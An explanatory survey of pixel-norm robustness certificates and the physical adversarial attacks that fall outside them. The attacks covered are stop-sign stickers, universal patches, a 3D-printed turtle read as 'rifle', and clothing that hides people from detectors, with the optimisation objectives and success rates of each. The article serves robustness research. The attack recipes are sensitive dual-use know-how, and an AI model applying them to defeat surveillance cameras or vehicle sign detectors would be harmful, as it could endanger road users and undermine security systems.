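# Adversarial patches and physical adversarial objects as a test of pixel-norm robustness certificates

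## What a pixel-norm certificate promises

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or "panda". In 2013 researchers found that they could change the label a well-trained classifier returned by altering the picture so slightly that a person would see no difference. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples. Stronger attacks defeated most of the defenses that followed, so some researchers turned to proofs. A pixel-norm certificate, or Lp certificate, proves that a model's output stays the same for every picture within a stated numerical distance of a given picture. The largest distance for which the proof holds is the certificate's radius.

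Attackers outside the laboratory have no reason to keep their changes within the pixel-norm distance a certificate covers. A sticker on a road sign, for example, greatly changes a small part of the picture. A physical attack is a change to an object in the world, or to the camera, that causes a model to misread the resulting picture. Whether a certificate covers such an attack depends on the threat model, the exact set of changes that the defender assumes an attacker can make.

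### Measuring a change

A classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. A gray picture of three pixels might be x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), where 0 is black and 1 is white. A color picture has three numbers per pixel. Pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, are often used at 224 × 224 pixels, which makes a list of 150,528 numbers.

Suppose an attacker turns x into the flat gray picture x′ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The difference is (0.3, 0, −0.4), and the common norms measure it in four ways. L0 counts the entries that changed, which gives 2. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. L∞ ("L-infinity") takes the largest single change, 0.4. The choice of norm matters because the norms disagree about which of two changes is the larger:

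| Change to the three pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels: (0.3, 0, −0.4) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| All three, slightly darker: (−0.2, −0.2, −0.2) | 3 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| One pixel, much brighter: (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The single bright pixel is a smaller change than the general darkening under L0 and L1, but a larger one under L2 and L∞. Most certificates use L2 or L∞.

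### Local robustness and certifiers

The property that a certificate proves is local robustness. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, give the usual definition. A classifier F is locally robust at a picture x, for a distance ε, if

F(x′) = F(x) for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The pictures x′ that meet the condition form a "norm ball" around x. The definition does not depend on the correct label, so a classifier that labels every picture in the ball around a panda picture "gibbon" is locally robust at that picture.

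A certifier is a program that takes F, x and ε and answers yes or no. It is sound if a yes always means that F is locally robust at x, and complete if a no always comes with a real adversarial example inside the ball. Deciding whether F is locally robust at x is NP-complete, and the running time of complete methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Certifiers for large networks are therefore incomplete, and their no may mean only that the bounds were too loose or the time ran out.

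*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) shows how wide that gap can be. Its experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 2/255, or two steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. One network, trained on adversarial examples, still labeled 73.3% of the test pictures correctly under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. But a verifier with up to ten minutes per picture could prove robustness for just 1.2% of the 500 pictures it tried. A second network, which De Palma trained to be easier to verify, labeled 70.7% correctly under attack and had a proven accuracy of 64.4%. Because the two networks resist known attacks about equally well despite this difference in what can be proven, a missing certificate is weak evidence that an attack exists.

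### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation computes a certificate by passing a lower and an upper limit for each pixel through the network, layer by layer, as Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) describe for L∞ balls in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. It takes the least computation of any certification method, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places it at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training.

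In the three-pixel picture with ε = 0.1, the first pixel lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the second between 0.4 and 0.6, and the third between 0.8 and 1.0. If a neuron computes a weighted sum of these pixels with weights (1, −2, 1), the midpoint of its output is 0.2 − 1.0 + 0.9 = 0.1. The half-width is the sum of the absolute weights times 0.1, which is 0.4, so the output lies between −0.3 and 0.5. In general, a layer with weight matrix W and offset b turns a midpoint μ and half-width r into Wμ + b and |W|r. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, acts on both ends of the interval, which here becomes 0 to 0.5.

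At the last layer, each label has an interval of possible scores. If the predicted label's lowest possible score exceeds the highest possible score of every other label, no picture in the ball can change the prediction. A few comparisons are therefore enough to cover infinitely many pictures. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalization of neural networks in the proof language Lean, includes this test as a theorem.

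Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are too loose. If two neurons both copy the first pixel and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0. But interval arithmetic doesn't track that both neurons depend on the same pixel, so it returns −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors accumulate over many layers, so engineers have to train a network specially to keep its intervals tight, which reduces its accuracy on unaltered images.

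### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works on any classifier f without requiring knowledge of its layers. It adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every number in the picture, records the label that f returns, and repeats this thousands of times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier returns the label that f returned most often.

A vote can support a proof because the noisy copies form a cloud around x. If an attacker moves x by much less than σ, the new cloud overlaps the old one almost completely, and most of the votes have to stay where they were. Let p_A be the winning label's share of the vote. Even for the least favorable f imaginable, an L2 change of size d can lower that share only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The winner keeps its majority as long as d stays below

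R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64, and 99% gives 1.16. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) starts from a slightly more general formula that also includes the runner-up's share.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the certifier uses a cautious lower limit estimated from samples, which makes the certificate probabilistic. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, follow common practice with 10,000 noisy copies and a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower limit for p_A is about 0.9993, so R cannot exceed roughly 3.2σ. For σ = 0.5 the maximum is 1.6, and the paper's ImageNet model at this noise level has a certified share of 34.8% at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2. Doubling the noise raises the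 maximum radius and gives a certified share of 24.0% at radius 2, but accuracy at radius zero drops from 74.4% to 56.0% because f must classify much noisier images.

Certification also takes a lot of computation. Lin and colleagues say it usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 passes through the network for each picture. *RRISE* (2026) calculates that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures at 100,000 passes each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Researchers therefore tend to report results on a small sample.

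Lipschitz networks can be certified without sampling because their design guarantees that the output changes by at most K times as much as the input. If the sign of a score f(x) decides between two labels, the label cannot change within a radius of |f(x)|/K, as Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) explain in *LipNeXt*. This certificate holds with certainty and is quick to compute, but the design constraint reduces accuracy.

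### Three uses of certification

"Certified defense" can refer to different things, which Mangal and colleagues separate by stage. During training, engineers can optimize the bounds to make the finished network easier to certify, but this alone does not guarantee anything about a particular picture.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly and that the certifier proves safe against every attack in the threat model. It estimates how the model will do on similar pictures under attack. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked pictures that the model labels correctly with its defense running.

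At run time the certifier checks each incoming picture, and the system can decline to answer when the check fails. The certified ball is centered on the picture the camera delivered, which the attacker may already have altered. If the attacker moved the original by less than the radius, the original lies in the same ball and would have received the same label. If the attacker moved it further, the certificate guarantees only that pictures near the altered one receive the same label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate shows neither that the label is right nor that the picture is clean. They imagine a classifier that gives every picture the same label with a vote share of 75%. Smoothing would certify all of its answers, although nearly all of them would be wrong. The practical value of norm certificates is disputed, but this limitation is a matter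 of logic.

### Current radii on ImageNet

The best L2 results come from smoothing with a denoiser, usually an image-generating diffusion model, that cleans each noisy copy before classification. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes and report the highest figures in the table below. They tested 100 pictures, so each percentage could be off by about nine points. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, put the randomness inside a Lipschitz network instead. They compared it with older forms of smoothing but not with those that use diffusion denoisers, which do better.

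| Work | Method | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Smoothing, denoiser, adapted classifier | L2, 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Same | L2, 1.0 | 79% | 64% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Same, more noise | L2, 3.0 | 68% | 29% |
| Sun and colleagues | Smoothing, off-the-shelf denoiser | L2, 1.0 | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| Dhar and colleagues | Randomized Lipschitz network | L2, 1.0 | 69.2% | 41.1% |
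| Hu and colleagues | Lipschitz network, no sampling | L2, 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| De Palma | Interval-based training, 64 × 64 pictures | L∞, 1/255 | 28.6% | 14.1% |

These radii are small. On the scale from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 1 can change one color value of one pixel from zero to full strength. Spread evenly over all 150,528 color values, it changes each by about two thirds of one brightness step. Dividing the radius of an L2 certificate by √150,528, or about 388, likewise gives the radius of an L∞ certificate. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that this conversion gives state-of-the-art certified L∞ robustness, although it looks crude.

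### Proofs and attack tests

Most defenses have no certificate. Their designers run known attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This count is an upper limit on the model's true robustness, since a better attack could lower it, whereas certified accuracy is a lower limit. De Palma's ImageNet model has a certified accuracy of 14.1% and an accuracy of 18.4% under AutoAttack, so its true accuracy against the worst L∞ change of 1/255 lies between the two.

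The upper limit can be badly misleading if the attacker in the test knows nothing of the defense. An adaptive attack is optimized with full knowledge of the defense. In 2020, Chiang and colleagues tried one on two filters meant to suppress adversarial patches before classification. Local Gradient Smoothing damps regions where neighboring pixel values change sharply, and Digital Watermarking masks regions to which the classifier's error is unusually sensitive. Against an ordinary attack with a 42 × 42 patch, ImageNet classifiers behind these filters kept 78% and 56% accuracy, respectively. Under the adaptive attack, accuracy fell to 14% and 13%. For Local Gradient Smoothing, the attack computed gradients through the smoothing step. Digital Watermarking has no usable gradient, so the attack treated that filter as if it did nothing when working backward through the network. This was not a strong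 attacker, since it could place patches only in the corners of the picture.

A certificate covers every change within its threat model, including changes made by attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't cover changes outside that model.

### The patch threat model

Those filters faced a different set of changes from the norm ball. Under the patch threat model, the attacker may set all pixels in one region of limited size to any values, anywhere in the picture, and may change nothing else. In the notation of Chiang and colleagues, the allowed pictures are

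{A(x, p, l) : p ∈ P, l ∈ L},

where A pastes the patch content p onto x at location l, P contains every possible content and L every location. A square of n × n pixels fits into a picture of m × m pixels in (m − n + 1)² places. For a 42 × 42 patch on a 224 × 224 picture, that makes 33,489 locations. Other shapes come for free, because an attacker with a square may leave part of it unchanged. Interval bounds can start from this set too, one location at a time.

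A three-pixel image is a point in a cube with sides of length 1. The L∞ ball with ε = 0.1 is a small cube around x, and the L2 ball is a small sphere. The possible one-pixel patches form three lines through x, each running parallel to an edge of the large cube from one face to the opposite one. Neither the small cube nor the set of lines contains the other. Darkening all three pixels by 0.05 gives a point inside the small cube but on none of the lines, while setting the first pixel to 0.8 gives a point on a line but far outside the small cube. An L0 ball would contain every patch of a given size, but also every scattering of the same number of pixels, which gives the attacker much more freedom than a sticker does.

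An L2 or L∞ certificate therefore guarantees that the model's label stays the same only along a short stretch of each line, close to x. Beyond that stretch, the label may or may not change.

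## How stickers, patches, clothing and 3D-printed objects fool image models

An attacker looks for pictures outside the norm ball whose label changes. A physical attacker cannot edit the picture and has to change something in front of the camera. Researchers have used stickers on road signs, printed patches, 3D-printed objects and clothing, and they design all four in much the same way. They choose a region of an object and adjust its colors step by step to move a model's output toward a wrong answer. At each step they average over many views of the object, so the printed pattern still works when the distance, angle or light changes.

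In most of the tests below, the attacker knew the model's structure and all its numerical weights. Such a "white-box" attacker can compute how a small change in each color would affect the output. A "black-box" attacker lacks this access and usually designs the pattern on another model, hoping it will also work on the target.

### Why one view is not enough

An object detector outputs boxes and labels for the objects in a picture, whereas a classifier outputs one label for the whole picture. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested whether attacks designed for a single picture survive printing. They cropped 100 photographs to the stop sign in each and altered each crop with three standard attacks on YOLO, a widely used detector. They then printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints. At half a meter,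 the most effective attack cut the share of signs that YOLO found from 65% to 29%. At one and a half meters, the same attack had almost no effect, as YOLO found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones.

A camera farther from the sign records it in fewer pixels, and fine patterns blur. Lu and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples might be only "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could build a pattern that worked from most views.

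Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed how to build one. Their method, expectation over transformation, optimizes a pattern so that it works on average over many simulated views, distances and lighting conditions. The attacker replaces the altered picture x′ with t(x′), where t is a random rotation, rescaling, change of brightness or other distortion, and maximizes

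E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

E is the average over random choices of t, and P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability that the model assigns to y*, the label the attacker wants. The function d measures how different the altered picture looks from the original x, and the weight λ sets how much that difference counts.

Because of the logarithm, one excellent view cannot make up for many bad ones. A pattern that gives the target label a probability of 99% in one view and 5% in nine others has an average log probability of −2.7. A pattern that reaches 60% in all ten views averages −0.5, so it scores higher in the optimization.

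Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures in this way, each toward a random wrong label, and tested each one under 1,000 random distortions. Inception-v3, a standard classifier whose internals they knew, returned the chosen label 96.4% of the time on average. The method gives no assurance for views outside the simulated range, which in this test included rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way. Widening the range generally requires a larger change to the picture, so an attacker who wants a pattern to work in the physical world has a reason to exceed the small distances that norm certificates cover.

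### The objective for stickers on a stop sign

On a real sign the attacker can change only the sign, not the trees behind it, and a printer cannot reproduce every color. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built both limits into one objective. They look for the color changes δ that minimize

λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* ) ].

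The mask M is a grid the same size as the picture, with ones where the stickers go and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying δ by M erases every change outside the stickers. The mask also sets the stickers' outline, which the team shaped to look like graffiti. Because the mask's position affects how well the attack works, the team first optimized changes across the whole sign under an L1 penalty, which tends to concentrate the changes in a few places, and then put the mask over those places.

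The first term is the Lp norm of the masked change, the same kind of measure that certificates use. But a certificate covers changes up to a fixed radius, whereas this term only penalizes the norm with a weight λ. If λ is small, the optimization can produce a very large change.

NPS, the non-printability score, comes from earlier work on printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition. For each color in the pattern, it multiplies the distances to all the colors the printer can produce, and then adds up the products. If a printer can produce only two grays, 0.1 and 0.9, a pattern color of 0.5 adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to the score, 0.8 adds 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and 0.9 adds nothing.

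The last term pushes the classifier f towards the target label y*, for example "Speed Limit 45". J is the loss, which measures how far f's prediction is from y*, and E averages this loss over pictures xᵢ of the sign. Some are real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and others are synthetic variations with changed crop, brightness or geometry. Eykholt and colleagues included real photographs because they expected simulation alone to miss some physical effects. Athalye and colleagues later used only simulated views to design printed objects that fooled classifiers, so real photographs are not essential.

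The alignment function, Tᵢ, adjusts the sticker pattern to match how the sign appears in photograph i. If the sign is small and tilted, Tᵢ shrinks and tilts the pattern before adding it to the picture. This lets a single printed design represent the stickers in every photograph.

### Results on road signs

The team trained two classifiers and attacked them with full knowledge of their internals. LISA-CNN, a small network that recognizes 17 kinds of US road sign, labels 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs with US stop signs swapped in, reaches 95.7%. In the lab, the team photographed each altered sign at 15 combinations of distance (5 to 40 feet) and angle (up to 60 degrees). For the drive-by tests, they mounted a phone on a car, drove toward the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth video frame.

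| Change to the sign | Classifier | Lab views read as the target | Drive-by frames read as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole stop sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Stickers in the form of graffiti lettering | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 | – |
| Altered arrow on a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | 11 of 15 | – |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

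LISA-CNN labeled an unaltered stop sign correctly in every view and every frame, so the changes to the sign caused the errors. The stickers left much of the sign visible, though the paper doesn't report what share they covered. The drive-by percentages come from a handful of recordings, and successive frames of one video look much alike, so these percentages are weaker evidence than the same percentages from separate trials.

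A more serious limitation is that the team cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame as the attack assumed. When they cropped at random but kept most of the sign in the picture, LISA-CNN gave a wrong label in 90% of cases and the target label in 70%. GTSRB-CNN gave a wrong label in 100% of cases and the target label in 60%. The crop therefore mattered much more for producing the target label than for causing an error.

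The same objective worked on Inception-v3, a much larger network. The network classified a microwave oven with one sticker on it as "phone" in 9 of 10 views, and a coffee mug with a sticker on it as "cash machine" in 10 of 14.

### The objection that detectors were not misled

A car's camera captures a whole street scene, so the car's software has to find the sign without anyone cropping the picture by hand. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two off-the-shelf detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the Eykholt team's published photographs and videos (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as the real ones. Lu and colleagues considered the result too clear to need a significance test.

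Lu and colleagues attributed this to cropping. Resizing a close crop to a standard size removes most of the effect of distance and slant, so the pattern was tested under less variation than the drive-by tests suggested. A detector's boxes are never exact, so the pattern appears at a slightly different position and scale in each. Detectors also use more pixels. The sign classifiers used 32 × 32-pixel images, while each YOLO prediction uses at least 64 × 64 pixels, plus some of the surroundings. Lu and colleagues said that nobody had yet shown a physical object that misled a detector, but they did not claim that detectors were immune.

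Two months later three members of the same group produced one, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They knew the internals of Faster R-CNN and lowered its average stop-sign score over frames from videos filmed while approaching a sign. When they digitally pasted the first of their three patterns into video frames, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 1 of 110 frames, compared with all 110 for the original sign. The same pattern failed when printed and glued over a real sign. Faster R-CNN detected that sign in 121 of 185 frames and the ordinary sign next to it in 109 of 187. Only the most extreme of the three patterns had a clear effect in print, with detections in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for the ordinary sign. The ordinary signs were smaller and therefore harder to detect, so these comparisons may understate the patterns' effect.

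When Lu and colleagues confined the changes to a small part of the sign, as a sticker would, the attack worked only occasionally and only on distant signs. They suggested that a detector's inexact bounding boxes act as a natural defense.

### Attacks designed for detectors

The Eykholt team first responded with a short paper, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), which reported stickers that fooled YOLO but left out the algorithm. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, described the algorithm.

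It had to deal with a much richer output. YOLO v2 divides the picture into 19 × 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each, which makes 1,805 boxes, and any one of them can report the sign. For a hiding attack, which makes a system miss a real object, the team replaced the classifier's loss J with the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

J = max over cells s and boxes b of P(s, b, "stop sign").

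Once the highest probability falls below the detection threshold, all the others are below it too. The team placed and rotated the sign at random during optimization because their first patterns stopped working as soon as the sign moved within the picture. They also replaced the Lp norm with total variation, the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels. This favors smooth patterns, which remain recognizable from further away.

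"Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors" filmed the approach to each stop sign from 30 feet away and counted the frames in which the detector reported no stop sign. The paper designed its patterns with access to the internals of YOLO v2, then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, a detector not used in the design.

| Change to the sign | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
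|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Two rectangular stickers | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The stickers did about as well as the poster on the known model in the lab. They lost far more effectiveness than the poster when the team moved outdoors or switched to the unknown detector, and they did especially badly when part of the sign was out of the frame. The paper gives no matching counts for an unaltered sign, so some of the misses may not have been caused by the attack.

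In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) compared altered stop signs with an unaltered one. They applied expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN, a detector whose internals they knew, and sought patterns that would make it give the wrong label to every region it proposed. The patterns filled the red area of the sign and left the white lettering alone, so that a person could still read it. They printed three altered signs, set each up beside a real stop sign in a parking lot, and filmed while driving toward the pair at 5 to 15 miles per hour. Faster R-CNN found the real sign in all 1,217 frames of the three videos, but reported the altered sign as a stop sign in only one.

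Making the detector report a chosen wrong label was harder than keeping it from reporting the right one. The detector labeled the pattern designed to look like a person as a person in 190 of 405 frames, and in most of the others it reported nothing there. Faint patterns also did much worse than conspicuous ones. In indoor photographs from 15 positions, the conspicuous "person" pattern kept the detector from reporting a stop sign at 14 positions, and the faint version did so at 2.

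The patterns also carried over poorly to other models. When Chen and colleagues ran the indoor photographs of their third pattern, which was not designed to produce a particular label, through seven other detectors, six found a stop sign in all 15.

Lu and colleagues were right about the signs they examined, but detectors in general offered no lasting protection. An attacker who designs a pattern for a particular detector can hide a sign from it in most frames, but the pattern has to be larger and more visible.

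An appearing attack makes a system detect an object that is not there. Eykholt and colleagues also tried one, using a sticker that could go on any flat surface. When they put several copies on a cupboard or an office wall and filmed from within 10 feet, YOLO v2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They called the result preliminary and had put much less work into this attack than into the hiding attack.

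*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questioned whether these attacks were a realistic threat. It called the altered signs "far from subtle" and argued that anyone willing to make such a visible change could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down. A self-driving car has to cope with missing stop signs anyway. Eykholt and colleagues could reply that people ignore graffiti but would notice and remove a bag. That is plausible, but their experiments measured only how models reacted. None of these tests ran the detector inside a working car, where software combines many frames before it acts.

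### A patch that works in any scene

An attack on a stop sign is tied to stop signs. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a printed patch that an attacker can lay next to any object, without knowing in advance what else will be in the picture. They chose the patch p that maximizes

E[ log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t)) ].

The function A applies the rotation or rescaling t to the patch, then pastes it into picture x at location l, as in the patch threat model. The average now runs over random pictures and locations as well as transformations, so the optimization cannot tailor the patch to a particular scene. The objective has no penalty for the size of the change, since the patch completely replaces the pixels beneath it.

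According to Brown and colleagues, patches work because a photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so a classifier learns to pick out the most salient one. The optimized patch is more salient to the network than any real object. In their demonstration, the ImageNet classifier VGG16 labeled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a sticker the size of a small object on the table, VGG16 labeled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

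For the systematic test, the researchers pasted patches digitally at random places into ImageNet pictures, using 400 pictures for each patch size. They optimized one patch on five classifiers together and tested it on the same five. For a black-box test, they optimized a patch on four classifiers and tested it on the fifth. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted at the same size, was much less effective than the optimized patches. The black-box attack needed a considerably larger patch than attacks that aim at one known model, one picture and any wrong label. The printed patch also had some effect on a commercial recognition app that they had not used to design it, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

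The patch kept much of its effect when its designers disguised it by keeping it close to a tie-dye pattern and cutting it into the shape of a peace sign. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) lists later patches that resemble QR codes and one that its designers optimized without training pictures, but which did no better than the original patch.

A small patch in one corner of a picture can change a detector's output for the whole picture, which matters for any attempt to prove a detector safe from patches. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to report a toaster where the patch was and label everything else as before. But *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a digital patch by Liu and colleagues that can sit anywhere in the picture, away from the objects, and still make YOLO miss them. It reduced the detector's mean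 average precision, a standard score that combines correct labels and correct boxes, from 65.70% to 0.02%.

### 3D-printed objects

Turning a flat sticker changes its appearance in a simple way, but turning a solid object brings different parts of its surface into view. Athalye and colleagues accounted for this by treating the whole rendering process as the transformation t. The attacker changes the object's texture, meaning the color of each point on its surface, but not its shape. For a given pose, each pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of texture colors plus a constant, so the attacker can calculate how a change in the texture would affect the classifier's output.

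"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" used ten digital 3D models, including a barrel, a dog, a sofa and a taxi. For each model, it optimized 20 textures, one for each of 20 randomly chosen wrong labels. It then rendered each of the 200 results in 100 random poses. Inception-v3 returned the chosen label in 83.4% of the images on average. The rate was far lower for some objects, and the standard deviation was 21.7 percentage points.

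For the physical test, they printed two objects in color and took 100 photographs of each from many sides. They had added camera noise and lighting changes to the simulated views, as well as random color errors, because a 3D printer's colors vary from one print to the next. Adding color errors serves the same purpose as the printability score, but the optimization finds a pattern that tolerates the errors instead of avoiding colors the printer gets wrong.

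Inception-v3 labeled the printed turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and labeled it a turtle in 2. It labeled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave another wrong label in 31, and labeled it a baseball in 10. It had labeled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball, so the pattern seems to have moved the network's answer toward a group of related labels.

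These attacks change the object's entire visible surface but not the background. They change each color less than a sticker does, because the objective penalizes visible difference. Athalye and colleagues measured this difference in LAB, a color space in which equal distances look roughly equal to people. Their turtle still clearly looks like a turtle, but the pattern on its shell is noticeable.

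### Clothing that hides people from detectors

Stop signs all look alike, whereas people differ in build, pose and dress. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, were the first to attempt a hiding attack for people. Their pattern was a board of about 40 × 40 cm, roughly the width of an adult's torso, which a person holds in front of the body. They minimized

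L = α L_nps + β L_tv + L_obj.

The first two terms again keep the colors printable and the pattern smooth. The third is the highest "objectness" score in the picture, which is the detector's estimate of how likely a box is to contain any object. The researchers optimized the pattern on photographs of many people, pasting it onto the middle of each person with random changes of size, angle, brightness and noise.

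Thys and colleagues tested their patches digitally on YOLO v2, a detector whose internals they knew, using the 288 test pictures of the INRIA pedestrian dataset. They measured how many of the people YOLO v2 found in the unaltered pictures it still found after a patch was added. It found 87.14% of them with a patch of random noise, 26.46% with a patch optimized to lower the objectness score, and 77.58% with a patch optimized to lower the score for the label "person". Patches optimized on the label also tended to make the detector report something else, and one came to resemble a teddy bear.

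Judged only by eye, from video, the printed board worked quite well as long as the person held it in the right place. It did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

#### Allowing for folds

Cloth moves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt!*, printed the Thys pattern on a shirt and found that it hid a moving person from YOLO v2 only 18% of the time. They therefore added a model of folds to the random transformations. It is called a thin plate spline, and it gives the distance by which each point p = (φ, ψ) of the pattern moves:

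Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σ cᵢ U(‖pᵢ − p‖), with U(r) = r² log r.

The first three terms shift, stretch or tilt the whole pattern, and each term in the sum bends it around one control point pᵢ. To get realistic values, Xu and colleagues filmed a person wearing a checkerboard shirt and tracked how the corners of the squares moved.

With this addition, and when the attacker knew the detector's internals, the success rate against YOLO v2 was 74% in digital tests and 57% with a real shirt. Many other clothing results come from digital tests, so they may overstate how well a real garment would work. A pattern made for one detector rarely works on another in the physical world, so Xu and colleagues optimized a pattern against two detectors at once, minimizing a weighted loss that gave the most weight to whichever detector was harder to evade at that moment.

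#### Covering the whole garment

An adversarial print on the chest stops fooling the detector when the wearer turns, because the camera then sees only a fragment of it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, looked for a texture that works whichever part is visible. They first trained a network that generates texture by applying the same operation at every position, so that it treats all parts of the cloth alike. Then they searched for a single tile whose opposite edges match, so that it can be repeated to cover cloth of any size. Any piece cut from this cloth contains a working pattern.

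They had T-shirts, skirts and dresses made from such cloth. Three people wore them and turned slowly in a circle two meters from a camera, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames for each garment. The clothes made several detectors perform worse from many angles. AdvCaT followed a year later. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes this design as both adversarial and natural-looking. Its pattern resembles ordinary camouflage, so the wearer is also less conspicuous to people.

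#### Results from 2025 and 2026

*AdvTiles* (2026) reports the highest recent success rate, an average of 86.2% across several detectors. It builds a camouflage pattern for clothing out of small tiles and optimizes both the tiles and their arrangement. It simulates views from different angles and distances with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft colored blobs. The researchers also made the clothing and tested it outside the simulation at various distances and angles.

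Averages like this can hide large differences between detectors. *VFACamou* (2026) compared older designs on eight detectors. The success rate of the Hu texture ranged from 8% on Mask R-CNN to 42% on RetinaNet, and the Thys patch reached 48% on YOLOv8 but 0.1% on YOLOv9. A garment that works well against one detector may therefore be useless against its successor, and the wearer usually can't tell which detector a camera uses.

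*VFACamou* measures success as the share of video frames in which the detector misses the person. At 24 frames per second, a success rate of 86% would still leave the person detected in about three frames every second, so a system that raises an alarm after a single detection would catch the wearer almost at once. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) therefore optimizes the texture over entire video sequences, with simulated cloth on a moving body, to keep the detector's confidence low throughout.

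Clothing can also fool detectors that use event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames and so do not capture color or static patterns in the usual way. *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (2025) describes a black and white clothing pattern that evades one such detector, with comparable results in simulation and outdoors.

Defenses designed against patches have not held up well against full garments. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested several published defenses for person detectors, and one set of clothes defeated them both digitally and physically. This is probably because many such defenses try to find and mask a small suspicious region. When the pattern covers a person from neck to knee, masking it would also remove the person.

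## How large physical attacks are when measured in pixel norms

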